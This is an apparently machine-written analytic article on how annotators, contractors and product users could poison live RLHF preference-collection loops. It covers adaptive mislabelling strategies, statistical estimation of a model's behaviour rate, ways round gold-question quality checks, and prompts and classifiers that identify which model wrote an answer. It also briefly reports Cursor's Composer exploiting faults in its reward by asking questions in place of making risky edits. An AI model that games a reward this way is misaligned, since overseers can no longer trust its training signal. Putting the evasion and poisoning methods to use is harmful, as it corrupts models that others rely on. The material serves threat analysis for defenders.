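# What attackers inside live preference-collection loops can observe, and what withholding it achieves

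## How a preference-collection loop works and who could attack it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, are hard to write down as a formula, while most people can pick the better of two answers. Because these judgements affect how the model later behaves, anyone who supplies them has some influence over it, and can use that influence for their own ends by labelling dishonestly.

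A language model writes an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece of text from a probability distribution. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The policy gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A checkpoint is a saved version of the policy.

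### One round of the loop

A preference-collection loop is the repeated cycle in which a developer samples answers from the model, collects judgements of them, retrains the model and samples again. One pass, from one checkpoint to the next, is a round. It runs as follows:

1. Someone supplies a prompt, either from a stored list or by typing it.
2. The current checkpoint writes answers to the prompt, usually two. Together they form a preference pair.
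3. A person reads both answers and marks one as better. That mark is the label.
4. The developer gathers many labels and trains on them. One route goes through a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers; the other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), changes the policy without one.
5. Training yields a new checkpoint, which the developer puts in place of the old one.
6. The new checkpoint writes the answers for the next batch of labels.

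*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop of this kind that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2022. Contractors chatted with the company's models and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly every week, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with their older ones, trained new reward models and new policies on the mixture, and sent the new policies back to the contractors. The researchers often deployed several versions at once, so the two responses a contractor saw could come from different models.

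The loop is used because a reward model becomes unreliable on answers better than the ones it learned from. Judgements of answers from the checkpoint now in training, known as on-policy data, cover those better answers. Bai and colleagues tested the benefit by training two models on datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from their earliest model, and the other was an even mixture that included comparisons from the weekly loop. Contractors clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

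### What training does with a label

Both routes from labels to a new checkpoint usually rest on the same assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose that r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The gap is 1, so the probability that an honest labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73. Out of a hundred honest comparisons, about 73 should favour A and 27 should favour B. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. A single vote for the worse answer is weak evidence that a labeller is dishonest, since honest labellers are also expected to cast some of these votes.

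To train a reward model, the developer starts with known choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe before proposing an alternative. In the standard recipe, the penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. The label for B also produces a gradient on the gap between the scores about 2.7 times as large as the label for A does. A label that contradicts the reward model's current scores therefore changes the model more than one that agrees with them. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting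 version.

DPO does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy's own probabilities can replace that model's scores. An answer's implied reward depends on how much more probable it is under the policy than under a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. A DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is large when the implied rewards contradict the label and small when they already agree with it. When training starts, the policy and its reference are identical, so the implied rewards are equal and every label, honest or not, carries the same weight.

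Neither procedure takes the reason behind a choice as input. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), standard DPO treats every label as ground truth. The guide also describes a variant that corrects for wrong labels by assuming that each label flips with the same fixed probability. That assumption may roughly fit honest mistakes, but it doesn't fit an attacker who picks which pairs to mislabel.

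Wrong labels can also be hard to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on conversation data that Anthropic had released, after swapping a random share of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered a reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it ranked correctly, by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, the smaller of the two models still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily, so the damage was measurable, but not by the accuracy check that a developer would be most likely to run. Random swaps across every topic are a poor imitation of an attack, because an attacker would concentrate on a few topics.

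### Fixed datasets and live loops

Much of the research on dishonest labels concerns datasets that are complete before training begins. In the original form of DPO, for example, the developer samples pairs of responses from the reference model, people label them, and training runs on the finished dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies label flips in this setting. The attacker must choose which labels to falsify before training, so anything they learn from the trained model comes too late to change a label.

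In a live loop, the attacker labels answers, the policy changes in response, and the changed policy produces the next round's answers. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) distinguish a static attacker, who moves once, from a dynamic attacker, who can watch the learning algorithm and choose each corruption based on everything it has done so far. They consider the dynamic attacker the relevant case for models that developers update periodically on feedback from untrusted people. Their dynamic attacker is deliberately extreme, with access to the full course of training, including the model's parameters, whereas a person at a labelling screen sees a few sampled answers. They concede that this assumption may seem unrealistic and adopt it because they want bounds that hold in the worst case.

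False labels in a live loop can also outlast the round in which they were collected. Bai and colleagues kept adding new comparisons to the old ones, so a false label from the first week would have counted in every later week unless somebody found and removed it.

### Three possible attackers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers of language models often rely on ordinary users as well as paid annotators for feedback. A person might therefore attack from any of three roles.

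An employed annotator labels answers as a regular job, for the developer or one of its contractors. When someone else fills the prompt queue, the annotator controls only the labels.

A contractor takes on tasks through a labelling platform. Bai and colleagues recruited theirs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and these contractors wrote the prompts as well as the labels. An employed annotator with the same screen would have the same control over both, because that control depends on the design of the task, not the terms of employment.

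A deployment user is a member of the public who uses a product and whose ratings or behaviour in it the developer uses for training. Deployment users normally write their own prompts. They often give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of choosing between two answers, and some training methods can use these ratings too.

None of the three writes the text of the answer. Hillel and colleagues make this the central restriction on their attacker, who picks the prompt and the feedback while the model always writes the response. The attacker can still pick a prompt that makes a particular answer likely, and then only has to reward that answer when it appears.

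Details of the task can increase or reduce this control. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the response that a contractor chose became part of the conversation, so each label also set the context for the next pair. Contractors could also state how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. A dishonest contractor could therefore have kept an inconvenient comparison out of the dataset by marking the preference as weak, but could not have given a false one extra weight by marking it as strong.

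Mathematical work generally assumes attackers who are more powerful than real labellers. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can intercept and alter the results of other people's comparisons. A real labeller can falsify only their own labels, so the number of tasks they are given limits how many false labels they can submit. Several labellers acting together could submit more.

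### What the attacker remembers

An attacker's history consists of the prompts and answers they saw while taking part, when they saw them, and the labels they gave. For a deployment user, it also includes answers they read but never rated. It usually doesn't include other people's labels, the reward model's scores or the training run's settings.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) specifies the order of events in its model. The learner selects a policy based on what it has observed so far, and the policy produces some behaviour. An honest label is then generated, the adversary sees it and decides whether to flip it, and the learner receives the resulting label. The paper distinguishes the learner's observable history, which holds the labels as received, from a master history that adds the honest labels, the flips and the adversary's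 random choices. A human attacker's history differs from both because it contains that person's own lies, which the developer cannot see, but lacks nearly everything else in the developer's files.

### Pair-dependent and history-dependent attacks

In a pair-dependent attack, the attacker fixes a labelling rule in advance, and the rule depends only on the prompt and answers on the screen. In a history-dependent attack, also called an adaptive attack, the rule changes with what the attacker saw in earlier rounds.

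Suppose an attacker wants a model to recommend an invented newspaper, the *Harbour Post*, to people who ask where to read the news. Under a pair-dependent rule, the attacker would mark an answer as better if it is the only one of the two that recommends the *Harbour Post*, and label honestly in all other cases. The attacker could write this rule down before the first day of work and follow it without remembering anything else.

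In a history-dependent version, the attacker tracks the share of answers to questions about news that recommend the paper. This share is a behaviour rate, the proportion of answers to a class of prompts that show a given behaviour. The attacker follows the card while the rate is below one in five, labels honestly to avoid attention once it rises above that, and returns to the card if it falls again. The same prompt with the same two answers might now get one label in March and the opposite label in May, which could not happen under the pair-dependent rule.

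This distinction has a close relative in the theory of online learning, which studies learners that act and receive feedback over many rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an adversary who sets the loss that a learner suffers in each round. For an oblivious adversary the loss depends only on the learner's current action. For an adaptive one it may depend on the entire sequence of actions up to that point. In symbols, the adversary is oblivious if

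f_t(x_1, …, x_t) = f_t(x'_1, …, x'_(t-1), x_t)

for every choice of the earlier actions: exchange the past for a different one, keep the present action, and the loss in round t stays the same. With the sampled answers in place of the action and the label in place of the loss, this is the March and May comparison again.

Under this definition, an attack can be planned entirely in advance and still be history-dependent. In the formulation of Arora and colleagues, even an adaptive adversary prepares all its loss functions before the game begins, because those functions take the past as an input. The *Harbour Post* tally is also history-dependent, even though its author can write out the whole plan on the first day. A plan to follow the card only in March is pair-dependent, since the date alone carries no information about the model. Adaptive attackers can also differ in how much they remember.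 An attacker who compares this round's answers with the last round's, and forgets everything older, is adaptive with a memory of one round.

Seeing the answers before labelling does not make an attack adaptive, since every annotator has to see them to do the job. The terminology in the research literature can be confusing here. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) analyses a "strong" adversary, who knows both options and the honest preference between them before deciding whether to flip the label. Every dishonest labeller is strong by that definition, which covers what an attacker knows about the current comparison but not whether they adapt to earlier ones.

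An attack on a live loop can be non-adaptive. Yang and colleagues designed their attack for online RLHF, where training and labelling happen together, but its rule uses nothing from earlier rounds. The attacker leaves the honest label unchanged if the attacker's preferred policy would produce the behaviour being compared, and otherwise draws a label as though that behaviour had a reward of zero.

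The instructions on such a card are just as easy to follow when the developer withholds information about the model, because they refer only to the prompt and the answers, and the developer must show both to get a judgement. Withholding is more of an obstacle to keeping the tally, because the attacker must be able to tell whether this month's answers come from the same policy as last month's, and whether a change in the count has anything to do with their own labels.

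## What annotators, contractors and users are shown

Labelling projects differ widely in how much they reveal of the information an attacker would need to tally the model's behaviour. Some of this information appears on the labelling screen, and the rest comes from instructions, colleagues, disputes over labels and the public version of the product.

### Paid labelling

In Anthropic's 2022 project (Bai et al.), contractors saw two answers, marked A and B, and a row of buttons for rating how strongly they preferred one. A pop-up window held the basic instructions. In a "red-team" version of the screen, contractors tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Labellers don't usually write the answers, but during the weekly loop, contractors from Upwork could edit one of the two, and the researchers stored the edited text as preferred over the original. This affected less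 than 10% of the loop's data. An attacker with this option would not have to wait for the model to produce a useful sentence.

Early on, about 20 Mechanical Turk contractors supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers later built a regular group of around 30 "select" workers, half of them from Upwork. The weekly loop produced 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks. If the select group did all of this work, its members averaged nearly 150 comparisons each per week. The Mechanical Turk half usually made 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons.

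*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more dispersed workforce, which labelled data for the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Three to five annotators then independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. They could also reject both. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. The finished dataset has 40,476 pairs, so each annotator contributed only about 19 to 32 labels on average.

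*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used a full-time team of 29 annotators to build preference data in Chinese. Each annotator made about 40 three-way comparisons a day, and so read about 120 answers. The system assigned prompts by category, based on each annotator's expertise and past performance. Annotators therefore could not choose their prompts, but a specialist could expect to receive prompts on one kind of subject regularly. That would suit an attacker who wanted to track a behaviour in that subject.

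HelpSteer3 and Cheems both collected judgements of answers from existing models, so neither shows annotators watching a single policy as it changes from week to week. They are evidence of how developers set up the annotation screen and divide the work.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation into people who rate Google's Gemini models for a contracting firm, GlobalLogic. One rater described receiving a prompt with two answers and choosing the one that best fitted the guidelines. Occasionally her task was to stump the model. GlobalLogic had 25 specialist raters in 2023 and later almost 2,000, before layoffs in 2025 left about 1,500 raters of all kinds. Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, which allows about 32 tasks in eight hours.

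Some raters knew more about the model than others. One could name the Gemini versions they had worked on (1.0, 2.0 and 2.5), while another complained that raters got as little information as possible and had no idea how their work was used. Google told The Guardian that the ratings help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a false rating at GlobalLogic would distort an evaluation, and could change a model only through decisions Google's staff based on that evaluation.

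### Feedback inside products

Deployment users see a simpler screen. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analyse feedback on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users talked to it on a public website and could give any of its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical", followed by a box for comments. About 31% of users gave some feedback, and 19% of conversations contained any.

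Other services ask users to choose between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and ranks them (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). The visitor controls the prompt completely but does not know which models they are judging.

A developer can also collect feedback without asking for it. Liu and colleagues studied the messages that users send after an answer, which may praise or correct it, ask for missing information or rephrase the original request. They hand-labelled every user turn after the opening prompt in 109 conversations and found that more than half contained such feedback. A user who writes "great, now do the next part" may not realise that the remark could become a label.

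*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial system that learns from user behaviour. Composer is the programming model of the code editor Cursor. The company puts checkpoints into the product, records how users respond and converts the responses into rewards. Part of the reward comes from the model's edits to a user's code. To compare versions, the company also measures how often those edits survive and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up message. Users see no rating scale and can't tell exactly which actions count. They may still learn something from the company's publications, because the same article describes two faults in the reward calculation that Composer had exploited. In one, Composer avoided penalties for risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead.

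### What each role can see

The following table compares the three roles. "Seen" means the participant has access to the item, "sometimes" means access varies between or within projects, and "hidden" means the participant had no access in the documented case. Anthropic's entries come from Bai and colleagues, HelpSteer3's from Wang and colleagues, Cheems's from Wen and colleagues, GlobalLogic's from the article that Casilli reprinted, BlenderBot 3's from Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena's from Liu and colleagues, and Composer's from Jackson and colleagues.

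| Item | Employed annotator | Contractor | Deployment user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts of their own choice | Sometimes: Cheems assigned prompts; GlobalLogic raters occasionally tried to stump the model | Sometimes: Anthropic's contractors wrote prompts; HelpSteer3's annotators did not | Seen: BlenderBot 3 users typed their own |
| Number of answers | Seen: three in Cheems, two at GlobalLogic | Seen: two for Anthropic and HelpSteer3 | Seen: one in BlenderBot 3, two in Chatbot Arena |
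| Model name | Sometimes: one GlobalLogic rater could name the Gemini versions | Hidden: HelpSteer3's guidelines mention only "different AI models" | Sometimes: public in BlenderBot 3, anonymous in Chatbot Arena |
| Rating scale | Seen: "good", "bad" or "same" in Cheems | Seen: six steps in HelpSteer3 | Sometimes: thumbs in BlenderBot 3, no scale for Composer's implicit signals |
| Guidelines | Seen: GlobalLogic circulated new rules in April 2025 | Seen: Anthropic put them in a pop-up window | Hidden, if any existed: BlenderBot 3 offered a menu of reasons |
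| Other people's labels | Sometimes: GlobalLogic raters met to settle disagreements | Sometimes: Anthropic tried peer review; HelpSteer3's annotators worked independently | Sometimes: Meta released BlenderBot 3 feedback after collecting it |
| Quality scores | Sometimes: a GlobalLogic supervisor questioned a rater about her productivity | Sometimes: HelpSteer3's multilingual annotators could appeal against bad ratings | Hidden: researchers sorted BlenderBot 3 conversations afterwards |
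| Notice of updates | Sometimes: a GlobalLogic rater knew of new Gemini versions | Sometimes: Anthropic announced new tasks on Slack | Sometimes: Meta named its new model BlenderBot 3x; Cursor puts new Composer checkpoints behind an unchanged "Auto" setting |
| Contact with other workers or users | Seen: Cheems annotators discussed disagreements | Seen: Anthropic's select workers shared a Slack channel | Hidden inside BlenderBot 3, though users could meet elsewhere |
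| The public product | Seen: Gemini is open to the public | Sometimes: HelpSteer3 used publicly available models; Anthropic called its project confidential | Seen: the feedback comes from using it |

Deployment users choose their own prompts and can return to the product at any time, so they can ask the same question every week more easily than most annotators can. Paid workers have more access to guidelines, colleagues and information about which labels the developer considers wrong. A person can combine these advantages by labelling for pay and also using the product.

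### Guidelines, forums and leaks

Paid workers learn from guidelines which behaviour the developer wants to reward. The Guardian reported that in April 2025 GlobalLogic gave its raters a document under which hate speech and sexually explicit material no longer counted as a safety violation if the model was only repeating what the user had written. One rater said the rule on racial slurs had already changed in February. Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed. Under the new rule, a rater who approved answers that repeated a user's slurs would be following instructions, so those labels would no longer look suspicious.

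Instructions can also limit what workers learn about a model. HelpSteer3's guidelines required annotators to flag and skip any task that depended on the assistant's identity, licence or other characteristics, even a request for words that rhyme with its name. This kept answers to such tasks out of the ratings, but annotators had to read a task before flagging it. Anthropic instead suggested that its contractors ask the model who it was and encourage it to admit that it was an AI. The answers can help to identify a model.

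Workers who are in contact with each other can spread what any one of them notices. Bai and colleagues messaged their select workers every day on Slack, where they announced new tasks, discussed difficult cases and heard about bugs. Workers reported, for example, that one class of model responded more slowly, and the researchers raised the workers' pay to compensate. Scale AI, a labelling company that supplied all of HelpSteer3's annotators except those for the multilingual part, runs community discussion channels with trained moderators.

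Workers have also built channels that developers don't control. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) cites Turker Nation, a forum where Mechanical Turk workers recommend tasks and discuss pay, and Turkopticon, a site where they review the people who post tasks. Most of this sharing is ordinary mutual help, but a dishonest worker could read honest workers' reports without recruiting any of them.

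Confidential material is sometimes open to people outside the project. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Scale AI had left private emails and training materials for three clients in unsecured Google Docs. Business Insider journalists found the problem by reviewing dozens of these public files. Anyone who found a link could have learned about projects they were not assigned to. Strangers could also edit some of the files, and anyone who changed the instructions could influence the labels of honest workers who followed them.

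### Quality control as a source of information

Developers check labels to catch careless and dishonest workers, but those workers can learn from the checks how to avoid detection. Developers commonly mix in gold questions, which are tasks they already know the right answer to. A worker who gets too many wrong may lose access to the job.

Gold questions are expensive, because an expert has to prepare each answer and the developer pays workers for labels that add nothing to the dataset. Developers therefore keep the set small and show the same questions to many workers. Checco and colleagues showed that a group of workers can exploit this repetition. Suppose that W workers each answer k gold questions, drawn at random from a set of G. On average, each gold question appears

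W × k / G

times. With 60 workers, 10 gold questions per worker and a set of 20, that is 30 appearances. If the developer collects three labels for each ordinary task, an ordinary task appears only three times. When only half of the workers compare notes, they see each gold question about 15 times and each ordinary task about 1.5 times, so the tenfold difference remains.

Checco and colleagues automated the comparison with a browser plug-in. It worked as follows:

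1. The plug-in removed details that could identify the worker and divided the page into separate tasks.
2. It reduced each task to a simhash, a short fingerprint that stays similar when the text changes only slightly.
3. A shared server grouped similar fingerprints and counted how often each group appeared.
4. The server checked whether the counts fitted two populations, one rare and one frequent, better than a single population.
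5. If they did, the plug-in showed each worker the probability that the task on the screen was a gold question.

The plug-in stayed idle until it had about 30 samples. It grouped similar tasks as well as identical ones, so slightly rewording a gold question did not defeat it. In an experiment with data from a real crowdsourcing platform, workers who used the system spent more time on the flagged questions. They did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

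The tool was meant to help workers answer gold questions carefully. Someone who wants to corrupt a model could instead use its warning to label the flagged tasks honestly and lie on the rest. The improvement in quality is weak evidence about that case, because it depended on workers who kept doing the other tasks properly.

A worker acting alone learns less from repeated questions, especially if the platform shows each gold question to a person only once. In preference tasks, the worker may also be able to guess which questions are gold from how clear the right answer is. A gold question needs an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute, and many preference pairs don't have one. Anthropic's researchers and contractors agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons they both judged. A pair in which one response is plainly terrible is therefore a better candidate for a hidden test than a close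 one. An attacker could label every such pair honestly to avoid failing hidden tests, but would give up some of the false labels with the strongest effect on training.

Bai and colleagues found gold labels hard to use in open-ended conversations, so they judged contractors mainly by spot-checking the quality of their writing. A contractor who wrote interesting prompts and then lied about the answers could have passed this check. The researchers also had contractors review one another's conversations, but agreement was a poor guide to quality. Contractors who raised difficult subjects received lower agreement scores, and frequent model updates kept changing what was being compared.

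In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels for each pair that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If three honest annotators give scores of 2, 2 and 3 and a dishonest one gives -3, the -3 is dropped and the pair stays in the dataset with the honest preference. If there are only two honest annotators, with scores of 2 and 3, the -3 creates a six-point gap and the pair is discarded. A lone dishonest annotator can remove a comparison this way but cannot reverse it. The filtering took place after labelling, so annotators did not see it on their screens.

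Face-to-face checks reveal more to annotators. In Cheems, two annotators labelled each prompt independently, then discussed any disagreements until they resolved them or passed the case to another team. A dishonest annotator would learn from the discussion exactly which label had attracted attention and what reason a colleague considered correct. Wen and colleagues also mixed samples with known answers into the annotation reviewers' tasks and kept creating new ones, which makes repetition a less reliable sign that a sample is a test.

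GlobalLogic's raters held similar meetings. One rater told The Guardian that the more domineering rater tended to bully the other into changing their answer. This is one worker's account, but Casilli, a sociologist who studies the people behind AI systems, also told the newspaper that motivated participants may sway a group's decision. A meeting called to correct a false label could therefore lead the second rater to adopt it.

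### Hostile and self-interested users

Xu and colleagues examined 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months of the chatbot BlenderBot 3's public deployment and classed 60,128 of them, about 26%, as adversarial. A conversation counted as adversarial if a safety classifier, a model that detects offensive or unsafe text, flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold the researchers called relatively arbitrary. In a conversation of 25 messages, about the average length, two flagged messages were enough.

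The figure measures offensive or provocative conversation, which isn't direct evidence of dishonest feedback, because a person who insults a chatbot may still rate its answers fairly. To test the ratings, Xu and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge each message in a sample and used the majority verdict. The table shows how often users reacted and how often the crowdworkers considered the messages good.

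| Measure from Xu and colleagues | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages with a thumbs-up | 2.58% | 1.48% |
| Messages with a thumbs-up that crowdworkers judged good | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Messages without feedback that crowdworkers judged good | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Messages users marked "inappropriate" that crowdworkers judged good | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Adversarial users rated messages less often, so they contributed a smaller share of the feedback than of the conversations. Their approval was also less informative. In standard conversations, a message with a thumbs-up was about seven percentage points more likely to be good than one without feedback, compared with about four points in adversarial conversations. Even in standard conversations, crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 44% of the messages that users had marked as inappropriate, so an attacker's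 false ratings could have gone unnoticed among the many honest mistakes and differences of opinion.

Liu and colleagues found a more direct conflict between what users reward and what developers want. They measured the toxicity of user messages from Chatbot Arena and from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free chatbot service. From each source, they sampled 1,000 messages whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints and 1,000 at random. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. Many of the praised exchanges from Chatbot Arena were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety restrictions, in which users encouraged the model to continue with something harmful.

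These users may have praised the model only to get the next answer, without any thought of how the developer would train the next checkpoint. A training method that counts praise as a positive label would still reward the harmful answer. The study does not establish how often this happens, because the observation about jailbreaks came from reading examples. The automatic detector, which sorted messages into praise, complaints and neither, was also right only 55% of the time on fully labelled conversations.

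### What stays out of view

Even a well-placed participant normally has no access to the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of the checkpoint in training, although Bose and colleagues assume an attacker who does. Openly released models are a partial exception. Meta had published BlenderBot 3, so a determined user could have studied the version on the website, but not the unreleased successor that Xu and colleagues were training on the feedback.

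Reward scores are hidden too, although participants sometimes see their effects. For part of Anthropic's project, the system generated several answers, most often 16, and showed the contractor the one that a reward model scored highest. The contractor did not see its score or the rejected answers. Composer's users likewise see the edits that the model proposes but not the rewards that their reactions produce.

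Participants cannot see the full dataset while a project is running, and the share each one sees varies widely. One of Cheems's 29 annotators handled about 3.4% of the team's daily comparisons. Anthropic's 20 most prolific contractors accounted for 80% of its data, so each would have seen 4% if they had split that work equally. The average HelpSteer3 annotator saw less than 0.1% of the pairs. A large workforce therefore limits how many answers one person can use to estimate a behaviour rate, unless workers pool what they see.

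Some developers later publish the data they collect. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons, NVIDIA released HelpSteer3, and Meta released conversations from BlenderBot 3, including users' feedback. A former labeller could search these datasets for their own work and compare it with everyone else's. The data comes out too late to guide their labels in the same project, but it could help them in the developer's next one.

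## What response pairs reveal about the current model

Annotators and users can't look up the policy's probabilities, but every answer they see is a sample from them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, write this as R ~ M(P), meaning that the response R is drawn at random from model M's distribution over responses to prompt P. One answer that recommends the invented *Harbour Post* shows only that the model sometimes recommends it, but a collection of answers allows a rough estimate of how often.

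### Estimating a behaviour rate

Suppose a participant reads 100 answers to questions about news, and six of them recommend the *Harbour Post*. The best single estimate of the behaviour rate is 6%, but quite different rates could easily have produced the same count. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates. One standard method works out its two ends separately:

- The lower end is the rate at which six or more recommendations in 100 answers would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring. This is about 2.2%.
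- The upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. This is about 12.6%.

The participant can be fairly sure that the rate isn't 30%, but can't tell 3% from 12%. Reading more answers narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Even with four times as many answers, the same proportion (24 out of 400) leaves a range of about 4% to 9%.

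Now suppose that none of the 100 answers recommends the paper. If the true rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 - p)^100

A model that recommends the paper in 3% of its answers has just under a 5% chance (0.97^100) of never recommending it in 100 answers. By the usual 95% standard, a model with no recommendations in 100 answers could therefore still recommend the paper almost 3% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of answers, so it falls to about 1% after 300 answers without a recommendation and 0.3% after 1,000.

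These calculations assume that all the answers come from one checkpoint and are drawn independently. The second assumption may not hold for pairs, because two answers to the same question usually resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. The participant therefore learns less about news questions in general from 100 answers in 50 pairs than from 100 answers to 100 questions.

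### The advantage of writing the prompts

Only answers to relevant prompts count towards the estimate. If one in 50 prompts in an annotator's queue asks where to read the news, an annotator who judges 150 pairs a week, roughly the workload of Anthropic's select contractors, sees three relevant prompts and six answers to them. If none of the six recommends the *Harbour Post*, the true rate of recommending it could still be as high as 39%.

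A contractor who writes the prompts could ask about news every time. After a week with no recommendations, the upper bound on their rate would be about 1%. The annotator who works from a queue would need 50 weeks to read as many relevant answers, and in a project with weekly updates the policy would have changed dozens of times by then.

Prompt writers can also ask questions that produce clearer evidence. "Name one newspaper I should read" yields an answer that is easy to count, while a general question about journalism may not produce a recommendation. But asking the same question hundreds of times would be conspicuous, and Chatbot Arena removes duplicate prompts as part of its quality control. A careful attacker would have to vary the wording, which makes the answers slightly harder to compare.

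### Recognising which model wrote an answer

An answer from another model contains no information about the policy in training, so a participant who wants to estimate a behaviour rate also needs to know which model wrote each answer. Occasionally the answer itself identifies the model. Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI* summarises a December 2024 TechCrunch report about contractors who had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Google's Gemini or a competing model had answered better. References to Anthropic's model Claude began to appear on the internal rating platform, and at least one answer included the sentence "I am Claude, created by Anthropic."

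The contractors also noticed differences in how the models behaved. One wrote in an internal chat that Claude had the strictest safety settings. Claude refused one prompt, while Gemini's answer to it included nudity and bondage. A contractor described Gemini's answer as a major breach.

Google DeepMind spokesperson Shira McNamara said the company compares models' outputs as part of its evaluations, in line with standard industry practice, but denied that it had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from training competing models on Claude without its approval, and Google would not tell TechCrunch whether it had Anthropic's permission to use Claude in these tests. If Google's account is right, the ratings were not training labels. The raters still worked out which company's model had written some of the answers and shared what they had learned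 with colleagues.

A participant who controls the prompt can ask the model what it is. Huang and colleagues asked seven models five questions about their identity, 1,000 times each. "Who are you?" worked best, producing the name of the model family or its maker in 92% to 100% of answers. Other wordings were less reliable; "How should I refer to you as an AI?" worked every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but never with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The answers usually gave only a family name such as "Llama", so this method can distinguish models from different companies but not checkpoints of the same model. Chatbot Arena discards votes on answers that contain a model's name, but Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might evade this filter by asking for the name in encoded form.

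Word choice can identify a model even when its name doesn't appear. Huang and colleagues built a detector for this purpose:

1. They chose a prompt and collected 50 answers to it from the target model, plus 50 from a mixture of other models.
2. They turned each answer into a list of how often each word occurred, ignoring word order.
3. They trained a simple statistical classifier on 80% of the answers to tell the target from the rest.
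4. They tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated the procedure for 200 prompts in each of eight categories.

With ordinary English prompts, the detector was right 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the target, compared with 50% for guessing. Even an answer's word count alone gave 67% to 78% accuracy. Prompts about mathematics or in languages such as Chinese made the models easier to tell apart, and with the best prompts accuracy exceeded 95% for most targets.

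This detector must be trained again for every prompt. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, instead trained one classifier to choose among 25 models, using 4,000 prompts per model. On new prompts, it identified the right model 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing, and the right model was among its top five choices at least 96% of the time. On answers from the real Chatbot Arena, it identified between 22 and 30 of every 30, across three models and two sets of prompts.

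Both methods require example answers from each candidate model. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' study has a list of the models on the site and can query each one directly. Chatbot Arena also reveals the models' names after each vote, so a regular visitor could collect labelled examples while voting. A labeller judging an unreleased checkpoint has neither of these sources. They could learn to recognise competing models and assume any other answer came from the developer's, but they still couldn't tell which of the developer's checkpoints wrote it.

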